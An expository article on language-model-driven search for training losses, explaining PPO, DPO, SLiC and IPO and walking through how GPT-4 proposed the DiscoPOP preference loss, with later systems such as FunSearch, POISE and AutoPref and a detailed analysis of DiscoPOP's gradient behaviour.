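# Language models that propose reinforcement learning and preference optimization losses

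## What is a training objective, and what does it mean to search for one?

Training adjusts a model to lower the value of a formula called a loss function, or loss. In objective discovery with language models, a language model writes a loss, a program trains a second model with it and scores that model, and the language model then receives the score and writes another loss. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 propose about a hundred losses for tuning a language model on human preferences, and named one of them DiscoPOP. According to the paper, human experts had devised every leading loss of this type until then. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, later applied the same method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns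 from rewards by trial and error.

A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss, and uses calculus to find the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. It then adjusts every parameter by a small step and repeats the cycle thousands of times. Some algorithms maximise a quantity instead, which is equivalent to minimising its negative. The term "objective" covers both cases.

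A loss is usually a stand-in for what an engineer wants, such as a robot that walks or an assistant whose answers people like, because these goals can't be differentiated directly. Many formulas could serve as the stand-in, and two that both look sensible can produce models of very different quality from the same network and data.

### Value-based learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward R and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

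Value-based methods learn a function Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and then simply pick the action with the highest Q. The standard update, which Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, restate, sets Q(s, a) to the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. For a small table of states this procedure converges on the true values. A neural network has no table entry to overwrite, so training lowers the square of the gap instead:

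δ = R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), loss = δ²

The gap δ is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the network estimates Q(s, a) at 5.0, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next action has a value of 6.0. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.4, the error is 1.4, and the loss is its square, 1.96. The target depends on the network's own estimate of the next step's value, which is known to cause problems. Kuba and colleagues note that the method was unstable with neural networks until researchers added several stabilising techniques, such as sampling from a memory of past experience.

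### Policy gradients, PPO and the drift function

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They use the advantage, A, which measures how much better an action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Each update should make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. But the data come from the old policy. After a few steps on the same batch, the new policy differs from the old one, and the advantages may no longer be accurate.

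Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, deals with this by removing the incentive to move far. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, start from the probability ratio r = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s), which equals 1 as long as the policy has not changed, and maximise the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip operation limits the ratio to an interval around 1, which runs from 0.8 to 1.2 when ε = 0.2. If an action has advantage 2 and its ratio has risen to 1.3, the unclipped product is 2.6, the clipped product is 2.4, and the minimum is 2.4. The minimum stays at 2.4 if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero and training stops raising the ratio. If the advantage is −2 instead, a bad action has become more likely when it should have become less likely. The minimum is then the unclipped product, −2.6, and the gradient lowers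 the ratio.

Clipping is a small part of the formula, but it has a large effect on performance. Schulman and colleagues compared variants of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping at ε = 0.2 scored 0.82. The same objective without clipping or a penalty scored −0.39, mainly because of a very poor result on one task, and the best of the alternative penalties scored 0.74. PPO dates from 2017 but is still a reference point for language-model training. For example, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the clipped objective as its background.

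The clipping can also take the form of a penalty, and for anyone who wants to search for a better objective this form is more useful. Kuba and colleagues take the plain objective r · A and ask how much the clipped version subtracts from it. The answer is r · A − min(r · A, clip(r) · A). Since −min(x, y) is the same as max(−x, −y), one can move r · A inside the maximum, and the expression becomes

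ReLU( (r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)) · A )

where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example with advantage 2 the penalty is (1.3 − 1.2) × 2 = 0.2, exactly the difference between 2.6 and 2.4. With advantage −2 the bracket gives −0.2, and the penalty is zero.

Kuba and colleagues call a penalty of this type a drift function. It must never be negative, and both its value and its gradient must be zero when the new policy equals the old one. They prove that any algorithm which maximises the advantage minus such a drift never lowers the expected return and converges to an optimal policy. The proof assumes that each update finds the exact maximum, but in practice a neural network takes only a few gradient steps towards it, so the guarantee holds only approximately. PPO is then one of infinitely many algorithms that share this template and differ only in their drift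 function.

### Preference learning: DPO, SLiC and IPO

Preference data consist of a prompt x and two answers, of which a human rater has chosen one, y_w, and rejected the other, y_l. The older way of using them is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It first fits a reward model R(x, y) to the ratings and then trains the policy, here the language model itself, to maximise

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

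The reference model π_ref is the language model as it was before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own answers, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without the reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begins with the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. Gathering both terms under one average shows that the objective is, up to constants, the negative KL divergence between π and one particular distribution:

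π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_opt is the best policy. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice, and at first sight this makes the formula useless. But one can solve it for the reward:

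R(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The usual model of human choice, due to Bradley and Terry, puts the probability that a rater prefers y_w at σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the two rewards enters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is β times a quantity that both models can supply directly, the log-ratio difference:

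ρ = log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

The quantity ρ measures how much more the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. DPO replaces π_opt with the policy being trained and maximises the probability of the ratings by minimising the loss −log σ(βρ), which equals log(1 + e^(−βρ)).

In an invented example, the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −42 and the rejected answer −38. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so ρ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. After some training, the policy gives the two answers −40 and −39. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 1, so ρ = 2 − (−1) = 3. With β = 0.1, βρ is 0.3, σ(0.3) is 0.574, and the loss is 0.554. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient for each pair is weighted by σ(−βρ), which has fallen here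 from 0.5 to 0.426, so a pair counts for less as ρ grows. In their experiments, the language model degenerated when trained without this weight.

The policy in the example still gives the rejected answer a higher log-probability (−39) than the preferred answer (−40). The loss has fallen anyway because it depends only on the change relative to the reference model.

DPO is one of several losses built on ρ. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes them all as f(βρ), with a different function f for each. DPO uses the logistic function above. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), which *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) adapted to human preferences, corresponds to the hinge function max(0, 1 − βρ). Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) corresponds to the square (βρ − 1)². The table gives the three losses for several values of ρ, with β = 0.1; the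 third row is the pair from the example.

| ρ | βρ | DPO (logistic) | SLiC (hinge) | IPO (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | 1.313 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.127 | 0 | 1.0 |

Losses in different columns are not comparable, so a loss of 0.49 under IPO is neither better nor worse than 0.554 under DPO. Training changes ρ to lower the loss within a single column. Under DPO, the loss keeps falling as ρ grows, but more and more slowly. Under SLiC, the loss reaches zero at ρ = 10 and stays there, so training stops increasing ρ. Under IPO, the loss rises again beyond ρ = 10, so training brings ρ back down. With β = 1 instead of 0.1, the SLiC and IPO losses would reach zero at ρ = 1, and the policy would stay much closer to the reference model.

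Two of these identities hold only for a simplified version of the original method. The original SLiC adds a supervised term that keeps the model near its earlier training. Its margin can also differ from 1, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains. The original IPO loss trains ρ itself to equal a fixed margin. If that margin is 1/β, the loss is (βρ − 1)² up to a constant factor. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses this form to show that a policy with zero IPO loss can still rank a pair in the wrong order. For example, if the reference model favours the rejected answer by 12 and the margin is 10, a policy with zero loss still favours it by 2.

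A search can vary the function f in a preference loss, just as it can vary the drift function in PPO. Trying a new f takes fairly little compute, because training is an ordinary supervised run on a fixed dataset and needs no reward model or new answers from the policy.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Filling such a slot automatically is an optimisation problem with two loops. The inner loop trains a model with one candidate loss. An evaluation then gives the trained model a single score, which is the candidate's fitness. The outer loop uses the fitness scores of the candidates so far to choose the next one. This is usually called meta-optimisation, or meta-learning.

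The loss is used at every training step and must have a gradient, while the fitness is measured once, at the end of training, and doesn't need one. The fitness can be the distance a simulated robot has covered, or a grade from another language model, called the judge. A search can therefore aim at something much closer to what the engineer wants than any loss could. However, each measurement of fitness requires a complete training run.

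Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, ran this type of search without a language model. They changed only the drift function of an existing PPO program, replacing it with a small neural network that takes r and A as inputs. The outer loop used evolution strategies, which add random noise to the network's parameters, train an agent with each noisy version, and shift the parameters towards the noise that led to high fitness, here the agent's return at the end of training. The search tried 32 versions in each of 672 generations, or about 21,500 training runs, and took two days on four graphics processors. They trained the network on a single task, a simulated walking robot called Ant, and the resulting drift function also beat PPO on most of the other tasks.

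That search had a warm start, meaning it began from a known, working algorithm, here PPO's drift function. When the researchers started from scratch instead, the network learned something like PPO's clipping, but only for negative advantages, and the agents did much worse. They suspect that the network needed far more training, so the comparison does not show how much of the success came from the warm start.

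### Three ways to write down a candidate

What a search can find depends on how it represents its candidates. A neural network, as in the example above, can take almost any shape, and small changes to its parameters produce small changes in the loss. All candidates share one structure, so a graphics processor can train many agents side by side. The drawback is that the result is a heap of numbers and not a formula. To get a formula, Lu and colleagues plotted the gradients of their learned objective, picked out two regular features by eye and wrote a two-line expression that reproduced them. It performed as well as the network. (They abbreviated the name of their algorithm to DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues then chose for an unrelated loss the following year.)

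An expression tree represents a formula. Each node holds an operation such as addition, a logarithm or a maximum, and the ends of the branches hold inputs and constants. Genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search, changes nodes at random, swaps branches between trees and keeps those that perform best. People can read the resulting formula, but they have to decide beforehand which operations the trees may contain. The search can also require many evaluations. Goldie and colleagues cite the search that produced Lion, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter steps), where a single run went through 30,000 functions despite a warm start. In reinforcement learning, each function would need its own simulation, and trees of different shapes are hard to run in parallel. For these reasons, they left direct tree search out of their experiments.

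The remaining option is free code. A candidate is then a function in an ordinary programming language such as Python, and it may contain conditions, averages over the batch, or anything else the language allows. Most random edits would break such a program, so they are a poor way to explore this space, but a language model writes code that mostly runs. Lu, Chan and colleagues name two advantages over the earlier options: nobody has to design a search space, and the model can use what it learned from its training text. According to Goldie and colleagues, searches with a language model typically evaluate tens of algorithms, while evolution evaluates thousands. The model's prior knowledge probably explains most of this difference. Goldie and colleagues also found that the approach was effective only when it started from a good algorithm.

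Both advantages have drawbacks. Lu, Kuba and colleagues built their network so that it met the conditions for a drift function whatever its parameters were, but code written without constraints has no such guarantee. If a proposer writes a penalty that is not zero when the policy has not changed, the convergence proof no longer applies, and only a deliberate check would reveal the problem. The proposer's knowledge also makes novelty hard to judge, because the papers on PPO, DPO and the f(βρ) family are public, and a large language model was very likely trained on those that appeared before its training ended. A candidate that scores well may be a new idea, a blend of two known losses, or a published formula under another name, and its fitness would be the same in each case.

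## How does a language model search for a loss?

Lu and colleagues found DiscoPOP through a long conversation with GPT-4, in which a program returned a score for each loss that GPT-4 proposed. Their paper includes the prompts and one complete run.

### The loop

The system prompt tells GPT-4 that it is a machine learning researcher testing loss functions for preference data. Each reply must be in JSON (a text format with named fields) and have three fields: a "thought" that explains the next idea, a "name" for it, and "code" containing a Python function. The prompt shows DPO as an example of a correct reply. It also asks the model to be creative and to "reference prior literature when possible", so the search is designed to draw on published work.

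The function receives four log-probabilities for each preference pair, one for each answer under the policy and under the reference model. It must return one loss per pair. β stays at 0.05, but the function may define its own constants. This interface allows losses outside the f(βρ) family, because a function can treat the two answers separately or use averages over the batch.

The first user message supplies a warm start, namely the code of four published losses with the fitness of each. DPO had 7.8875, SLiC's hinge loss 7.88125 and IPO 7.84. The fourth, a pairwise version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), had 7.603. After that, the loop repeats these steps:

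1. GPT-4 replies with a new loss.
2. A program runs unit tests on the code, for example to check that the output has the right shape. If a test fails, the program sends back the error message and asks for the next proposal.
3. If the code passes, the program trains a model with the loss and measures the model's fitness.
4. The program sends back the fitness and asks for the next proposal.

The inner loop trains a version of Gemma, Google's open model with 7 billion parameters, that had already been trained on example conversations. Training takes only about 110 steps, in batches of 128, to go twice through about 7,000 preference pairs. The learning rate and the other settings are the same for every candidate. The trained model then answers the 80 two-turn questions of the MT-Bench benchmark. GPT-4, now as judge, grades the answers from 0 to 10, and the average grade is the candidate's fitness.

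One training run takes about 30 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors, or 4 GPU-hours. The search evaluated about 100 losses over more than one such conversation, so training took about 400 GPU-hours, or roughly two days on one machine with eight processors, not counting the compute used by the judge. At 4 GPU-hours each, the roughly 21,500 training runs of the earlier drift-function search would have taken 86,000 GPU-hours.

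The researchers chose the final loss themselves. They tested the seven best losses on other tasks and gave the name DiscoPOP to one that did consistently well on them, although its fitness of 7.916 was only the sixth highest of the seven. They also chose the language model that proposed the losses. Sakana AI, where some of them worked, reports that Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3 could write suitable losses too, but that the team wanted to see what a frontier model could do.

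### One run from start to finish

The printed run contains 18 proposals. Four failed the unit tests and 14 received a score, but only one of these beat DPO's 7.8875.

| No. | Proposed loss | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO with a margin of 0.1 subtracted from ρ | 7.709 |
| 2 | DPO with a margin that depends on the policy's confidence | 7.519 |
| 3 | Logistic loss plus hinge loss | 7.738 |
| 4 | The same, with weights 2 and 0.5 | 7.856 |
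| 5 | Logistic and hinge loss, mixed in proportions set by σ(ρ) | 7.669 |
| 6 | Logistic loss squared | 7.601 |
| 7 | Focal loss: more weight on pairs with a low ρ | 7.841 |
| 8 | DPO with ρ divided by 2 | 7.869 |
| 9 | Label smoothing | invalid |
| 10 | Label smoothing, corrected | 6.425 |
| 11 | DPO with weights that depend on a pair's place in the batch | 7.872 |
| 12 | PADLL: DPO with half the weight on pairs with a negative ρ | **7.941** |
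| 13 | PADLL with a margin of 0.2 | 7.613 |
| 14 | Triplet loss, borrowed from embedding learning | invalid |
| 15 | Triplet loss, revised | invalid |
| 16 | Separate margins for the two answers | invalid |
| 17 | Separate margins, corrected | 7.525 |
| 18 | Logistic loss times the distance from the reference model | 7.331 |

The median score is 7.69, about 0.2 below DPO's. Most proposals therefore produced a worse model than DPO did, at least by this measure, and the run succeeded because of a single candidate, PADLL (Performance Adaptive Decay Logistic Loss).

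Some proposals barely differ from the losses in the first message. No. 8 is DPO with β = 0.025 instead of 0.05. In No. 1, β multiplies the margin of 0.1, so the input to the logistic function shifts by only 0.005. No. 1 is therefore almost identical to DPO, yet it scored 0.18 lower, which suggests that the fitness is noisy. No. 5 is more interesting because it uses σ(ρ) to switch gradually from one loss to another. DiscoPOP has the same structure, with an exponential loss in place of the hinge.

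GPT-4 sometimes misreads the scores in its stated thoughts, but it clearly reacts to them. When a score goes up, it usually refines the idea, as in the step from No. 3 to No. 4, and when a score drops, it usually tries something else. Nothing in the loop makes it return to an earlier success. GPT-4 refined PADLL, the best loss of the run, only once, in No. 13, which scored much lower. It then moved on to triplet losses and margins and did not come back to PADLL in the five remaining proposals.

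The error messages helped only in part. Nos. 9, 15 and 16 failed because each returned one average for the whole batch instead of one loss per pair. The first error message was still in the conversation when GPT-4 repeated the mistake. No. 14 failed with a less helpful message about a missing value, probably because the function never uses the policy's log-probability for the rejected answer, so there is no gradient for it. GPT-4's revision left this unchanged.

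Unit tests save training time by rejecting bad proposals before training, but they let through some losses that cannot work. No. 18, for example, passed the tests and used a full training run. It multiplies a positive number by the distance between the policy and the reference model. The two models are identical at the start of training, so the distance and the loss are both zero. Since this loss can never be negative, training starts at the minimum and cannot lower it further.

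### How much does the feedback matter?

A language model trained on the literature could list a hundred plausible losses without seeing any scores. To find out what the scores add, Lu and colleagues used a task that needs much less compute, CIFAR-10, in which a network sorts small pictures into ten classes. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, with each candidate loss for five passes through the data and gave GPT-4 its validation accuracy.

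The search began with a label-smoothed variant of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain. GPT-4 tuned the smoothing, then tried a squared-error loss, which did better. It then combined the two ideas for another large gain. According to the paper, all the discovered losses beat plain cross-entropy. The best three also worked with other network architectures and in training runs of 100 passes through the data.

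When GPT-4 was not given the scores, the results were worse and improved less often from one proposal to the next. The paper attributes this to the model being unable to refine its ideas without the scores. This is the most direct evidence that the loop does more than reproduce known losses, although the paper doesn't mention repeating the comparison.

Changes to the form of the feedback mattered little. In averages over three runs each, the search was about equally successful

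- at sampling temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 (the temperature sets how random the model's choice of words is);
- with the full history in order of time, with only the best losses, and with the best losses sorted by score;
- with and without the earlier "thoughts" in the history;
- with and without invalid code and its error messages.

These results come from a task where even simple changes beat the standard loss. Preference training leaves less room for improvement, as the printed run shows, and the details might matter more there. *EvoRank* (2026), a study of language-model search for ranking systems, also gives more importance to error messages, recommending rejection messages that the model can learn from. It recommends measuring the noise of the evaluation before starting the loop, and testing one hand-built candidate to see whether the search space offers any effect larger than that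 noise.

### Populations and islands

When the search runs as a single conversation, the language model chooses at every step whether to refine an earlier candidate or explore a new one. Most later systems take over part of this choice by storing many candidates and selecting which ones, called parents, to show the model next. According to *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), the two main choices in designing such a system are how the language model changes the parents and how the system samples them.

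FunSearch, the best-known system of this kind, predates DiscoPOP. It was built by Google DeepMind and used a PaLM 2-based model as the mutation operator of an evolutionary search. According to *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026), FunSearch ran code in a sandbox, evolved several populations in parallel, and gave the model feedback from the highest-scoring programs. One of its results was on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three on a line. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) reports that only 4 of 140 independent runs found this result. That success rate is acceptable when programs are quick to check, but it would be a serious problem if every candidate needed a training run.

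Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the idea to algorithms and hardware kernels, the low-level routines that run on a chip. OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, combines separate populations with an archive of earlier programs.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) uses a population search to find complete update rules for reinforcement learning, meaning the loss and any extra networks or memory it needs. The search divides candidates into populations called islands, which evolve separately so that one early success can't take over the whole search. Each island produces 24 new candidates in each of ten generations. A new candidate replaces the island's weakest member if its fitness is at least the island's average.

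About two thirds of the new candidates come from a large mutation, in which the language model rewrites one whole component of an update rule. The researchers dropped small edits because early candidates had structural faults that small edits could not repair. The other candidates come from crossover, in which the model combines two parents. The system draws the first parent by fitness and the second according to

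½ · fitness + ½ · difference from the first parent

Fitness and difference both range from 0 to 1, and difference is the edit distance between the two parents' code. Suppose a candidate partner has a fitness of 0.6 but is nearly a copy of the first parent, with a difference of 0.1. Its total is 0.35. A weaker rule with a fitness of 0.4 and a difference of 0.7 gets 0.55, so it is more likely to be chosen. Without the difference term, crossover would often combine a rule with a recent copy of itself.

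During the search, the language model may not use temporal-difference errors, targets built from the agent's own value estimates, or the actor-critic structure, which pairs a policy with a learned value function. This ban is the strongest push towards exploration because it rules out most of the standard algorithms that the model might otherwise reproduce. The best rules are refined only after the search, when the language model suggests a range for each of their constants and a program tries random values from those ranges.

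The search takes a lot of compute because testing each candidate requires training 25 agents, on five tasks with five random seeds each. One generation took about 30 hours on four A100 processors, or 120 GPU-hours, so a run of ten generations took about 1,200 GPU-hours. That is three times the compute used for training in the entire DiscoPOP search, even though training an agent on a simulated control task is a far smaller job than training a language model.

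The choice of proposer also made a large difference. In two runs each, GPT-5.2 reached a final fitness between 0.65 and 0.69, and Claude 4.5 Opus reached between 0.37 and 0.47. Sakana AI had suggested combining several proposers as a next step after DiscoPOP. Each search here used only one model, so the experiment does not test whether a mixture would beat the better model alone.

### Archives and agents

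In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hand more of the research process to the language model. Their system, POISE, searches for variants of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a relative of PPO that samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards with the group's average. Gemini 3 Pro is the proposer and also does the work of the system's other agents. The inner loop trains a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 mathematics problems, and the fitness is a weighted average over six mathematics tests.

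For each parent, the agents write several proposals, rank them for logic, feasibility, novelty and expected gain, and implement only the best one. They then check whether the code matches the idea, correct it within a fixed number of attempts, train the model, and write a reflection on what probably caused the result. The archive stores the idea, code, training curves, scores and reflection, with links to parents and descendants. Later proposals can build on an explanation of a failure, whereas GPT-4 in the DiscoPOP search received only a numerical score. These explanations may be wrong, and Xia and colleagues call them hypotheses, because no controlled experiment separates the possible causes.

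POISE chooses parents by adding up a candidate's score, its difference from other candidates, and a statistical estimate of how good its descendants are likely to be. A weak candidate can therefore remain a parent if it seems likely to lead to better ones. In a search of 63 variants, one scored 44.2, well below plain GRPO's 47.8, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded it. The best algorithm of the search, which scored 52.5, descended from that variant.

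Xia and colleagues reviewed 21 rounds in which the system had selected three parents. In 11 of them, the best later descendant did not come from the parent with the highest score. If scores were unrelated to which parent produced the best descendant, one would expect this in 14 of the 21 rounds, since two of every three parents are not the top one. The score was a weak guide at best, and in a single search the difference between 11 and 14 could easily be chance.

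A plain-language instruction can also steer such a search. When the researchers asked for shorter answers without reducing accuracy, six of ten new variants shortened the answers, and four of those six also scored higher than GRPO.

### Cheaper tests before training

A search can also explore more candidates if it rejects bad ones earlier. *AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches for preference losses that train networks to plan routes and schedules. It needs no human raters because, of two solutions, the one with the lower objective value counts as preferred. The paper describes its search loop as standard and focuses on the steps around it.

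Before any training, a candidate loss must pass tests of its behaviour as well as its format. It must run fast enough and return finite gradients. If the program swaps the better and worse solutions, the gradients must change sign, because otherwise the loss does not express a preference. The loss must also stay nearly the same when all costs are rescaled, so it doesn't depend on the size of the problem.

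Candidates that pass get two short training runs, one from a fresh network and one from a partly trained network. A candidate's fitness is its average improvement over a published loss under the same conditions. A single short run from a fresh network would favour losses that help early in training and fail later.

AutoPref splits the search into two stages. In the first, all pairs count equally and the proposer looks for the loss on a single pair. In the second, this loss stays fixed and the proposer looks for a rule that gives some pairs more weight than others. Splitting the search makes it easier to tell which part caused a bad score, but it can miss a combination whose parts work only together. The loss and the weighting rule interact. On the travelling salesman problem, the new loss alone reduced the average route length by 0.0039 and the new weights alone by 0.0011, while both together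 reduced it by 0.0067, more than the sum. On a scheduling problem, the combined gain was smaller than the sum.

A filter also removes near-copies from the set of parents. Gu and colleagues found that once a pattern scores well, a language model tends to propose small variations of it. PADLL had the opposite problem, and both problems come from letting the proposer decide how much to refine and how much to explore.

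All these systems leave the model that makes the proposals unchanged. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) trains it during the search. The scores rank the model's programs, so any two form a preference pair, and a DPO-type loss makes the model more likely to write programs like the better one. The study applied this to combinatorial problems, not to training losses.

### Many short searches or one long one?

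With any design, researchers must also decide how to divide their proposals among searches. Five separate searches of 20 proposals explore more starting points, while one search of 100 allows more refinement. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Evolution or Illusion?*, using three population-based systems on tasks from computer systems and mathematics. They ran the systems 40 times on each task, with 200 proposals per run.

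No single way of dividing the budget into runs was best in every case. On a scheduling task for language-model servers, with a tenth of the budget, one system did best with 4 runs of 196 proposals each, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. The ranking of the systems also changed with the number of runs. On a data-transfer task, the system that ranked last with one run ranked first with 40.

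These experiments were feasible because testing a candidate did not require training a large model. The DiscoPOP search used 4 GPU-hours per candidate. At that rate, the 8,000 proposals for one system on one task would take 32,000 GPU-hours. Researchers who search for losses must therefore choose the division largely by guesswork, and comparing two search methods on one or two runs each gives little evidence about which is better.

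## What is the DiscoPOP loss, and how does it behave?

DiscoPOP mixes two losses, in proportions that depend on ρ. With x = βρ, the formula is

f(x) = (1 − σ(x/τ)) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + σ(x/τ) · e^(−x), where τ = 0.05

The expression log(1 + e^(−x)) is DPO's logistic loss, and e^(−x) is the exponential loss, an old alternative from classification. The sigmoid σ(x/τ) sets the weight of the exponential part. Because τ is small, this weight climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 within a short interval around x = 0. Lu and colleagues call the formula the log-ratio modulated loss, or LRML. (They print it in two consecutive lines, the first of which has a wrong sign in front of the logistic part. The second line agrees with GPT-4's code.)

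The table gives some values at β = 0.05, the setting of the search.

| ρ | x = βρ | Weight of exponential part | Logistic (DPO) | Exponential | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.5 | 0.000 | 0.974 | 1.649 | 0.974 |
| −4 | −0.2 | 0.018 | 0.798 | 1.221 | 0.806 |
| −2 | −0.1 | 0.119 | 0.744 | 1.105 | 0.787 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.847 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.644 | 0.905 | 0.874 |
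| 4 | 0.2 | 0.982 | 0.598 | 0.819 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.474 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

For negative x, DiscoPOP is practically the same as DPO. This avoids the main drawback of the exponential loss, which is its very heavy penalty on large errors. At x = −5, the exponential loss is 148, while DPO's logistic loss is 5.0. For positive x, DiscoPOP is practically the exponential loss, whose slope is 1 + e^(−x) times as steep as DPO's. The slope is therefore about 1.6 times as steep as DPO's at x = 0.5 and about 1.4 times as steep at x = 1. Lu and colleagues write that the exponential part emphasises larger differences more strongly, but the ratio of its slope to DPO's falls toward 1 as ρ grows.

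Unusually, the loss rises between ρ = −2 and ρ = 2, in the middle of the table, although training is meant to increase ρ. The DiscoPOP loss is not convex in ρ, and has a local minimum just left of zero and a local maximum just right of it. DPO, SLiC and IPO are all convex, so they have no second valley in which training could get stuck.

### Why the loss rises at the start of training

Every pair starts at x = 0, and the slope there decides which way the first step goes. With s = σ(x/τ) for the weight, the product rule gives

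f′(x) = −(1 − s) · σ(−x) − s · e^(−x) + (s(1 − s)/τ) · (e^(−x) − log(1 + e^(−x)))

The first two terms are the slopes of the two losses, and both are negative. The third term comes from the weight itself. As x grows, weight moves from the logistic loss to the exponential loss, which is the larger of the two at every x, and this raises the total. At x = 0 the weight is ½, and the slope is

f′(0) = −¼ − ½ + (1 − ln 2)/(4τ) = −0.75 + 1.53 ≈ +0.78

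Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the first step lowers ρ. It teaches the policy to favour the rejected answers.

This happens only because GPT-4's code differentiates through the weight. Treating the weight as a constant when computing the gradient would take one extra PyTorch command. The third term would then disappear, the slope at zero would be −0.75, and training would raise ρ from any starting point.

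The third term also shrinks as τ grows. The slope at zero is negative once τ exceeds (1 − ln 2)/3, or about 0.102. The loss still rises slightly just left of zero until τ reaches about 0.11, and above that it decreases everywhere.

Lu and colleagues describe the loss as having "negative gradients at the starting point", and they find this surprising. They probably mean the direction of the update, which is the reverse of the slope, because a negative slope would not be surprising when DPO has one too. They also plot the gradient against ρ on an axis that reaches +0.04, which fits a positive slope, since 0.78β is 0.039.

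The paper makes a second error in the positions of the low point and the peak, which it places at βρ = −2.37 and βρ = 1.44, with losses of 0.786 and 0.878. At βρ = 1.44, the formula gives a loss of 0.237. It matches the reported losses if the two numbers are instead values of ρ at β = 0.05, which puts the low point at x = −0.119 and the peak at x = 0.072. Taken literally, the printed labels would put the peak at ρ = 28.8 instead of 1.44.

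### How training gets past the peak

If every pair moved separately and in tiny steps, all of them would slide from ρ = 0 to the low point at −2.37 and stay there. But in an experiment with film reviews, described below, 92% of the training pairs ended up beyond the peak.

The likely explanation is that the peak is low and close to the starting point. It lies only 0.032 above the loss at the start, and ρ is built from the log-probabilities of whole answers, which are sums over all their tokens. For two answers of 100 tokens each, a shift of less than 0.01 in the average log-probability per token is enough to reach ρ = 1.44. A normal training step can easily move some pairs that far by accident. After that, training on these pairs increases ρ further, while pairs at the low point contribute no gradient. Since all pairs share the same parameters, and the preferred answers usually have something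 in common, updates from the first pairs to pass the peak probably move many others past it too.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the rising stretch might help by introducing a curriculum (an order in which training takes up its examples) or by adding randomness, but they report no experiment that isolates its effect. The closest comparison is with CELL, another loss from the same search, which mixes the same two parts in fixed halves and so has no peak. CELL's fitness of 7.925 was slightly higher than DiscoPOP's, but it did worse on a later dialogue test. CELL also keeps the exponential part at negative x, where it penalizes large errors heavily. At x = −2, CELL gives a loss of 4.76 and DiscoPOP 2.13. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the peak from the effect of this heavier penalty. A run of DiscoPOP with the weight treated as a constant would separate them.

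During the search, Lu and colleagues tracked the accuracy of four losses on held-out preference pairs, measured as the share of pairs with a positive ρ. DiscoPOP was less accurate than DPO, SLiC and PADLL. This may be partly because pairs that remain near the loss's low point have a negative ρ and count as errors. The researchers note that results on the held-out pairs hardly predicted the judge's grades.

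### Where τ comes from

GPT-4's function contains no τ. It uses σ(ρ) as the weight and applies β only inside the two losses. At β = 0.05 this makes no difference, since βρ/0.05 equals ρ.

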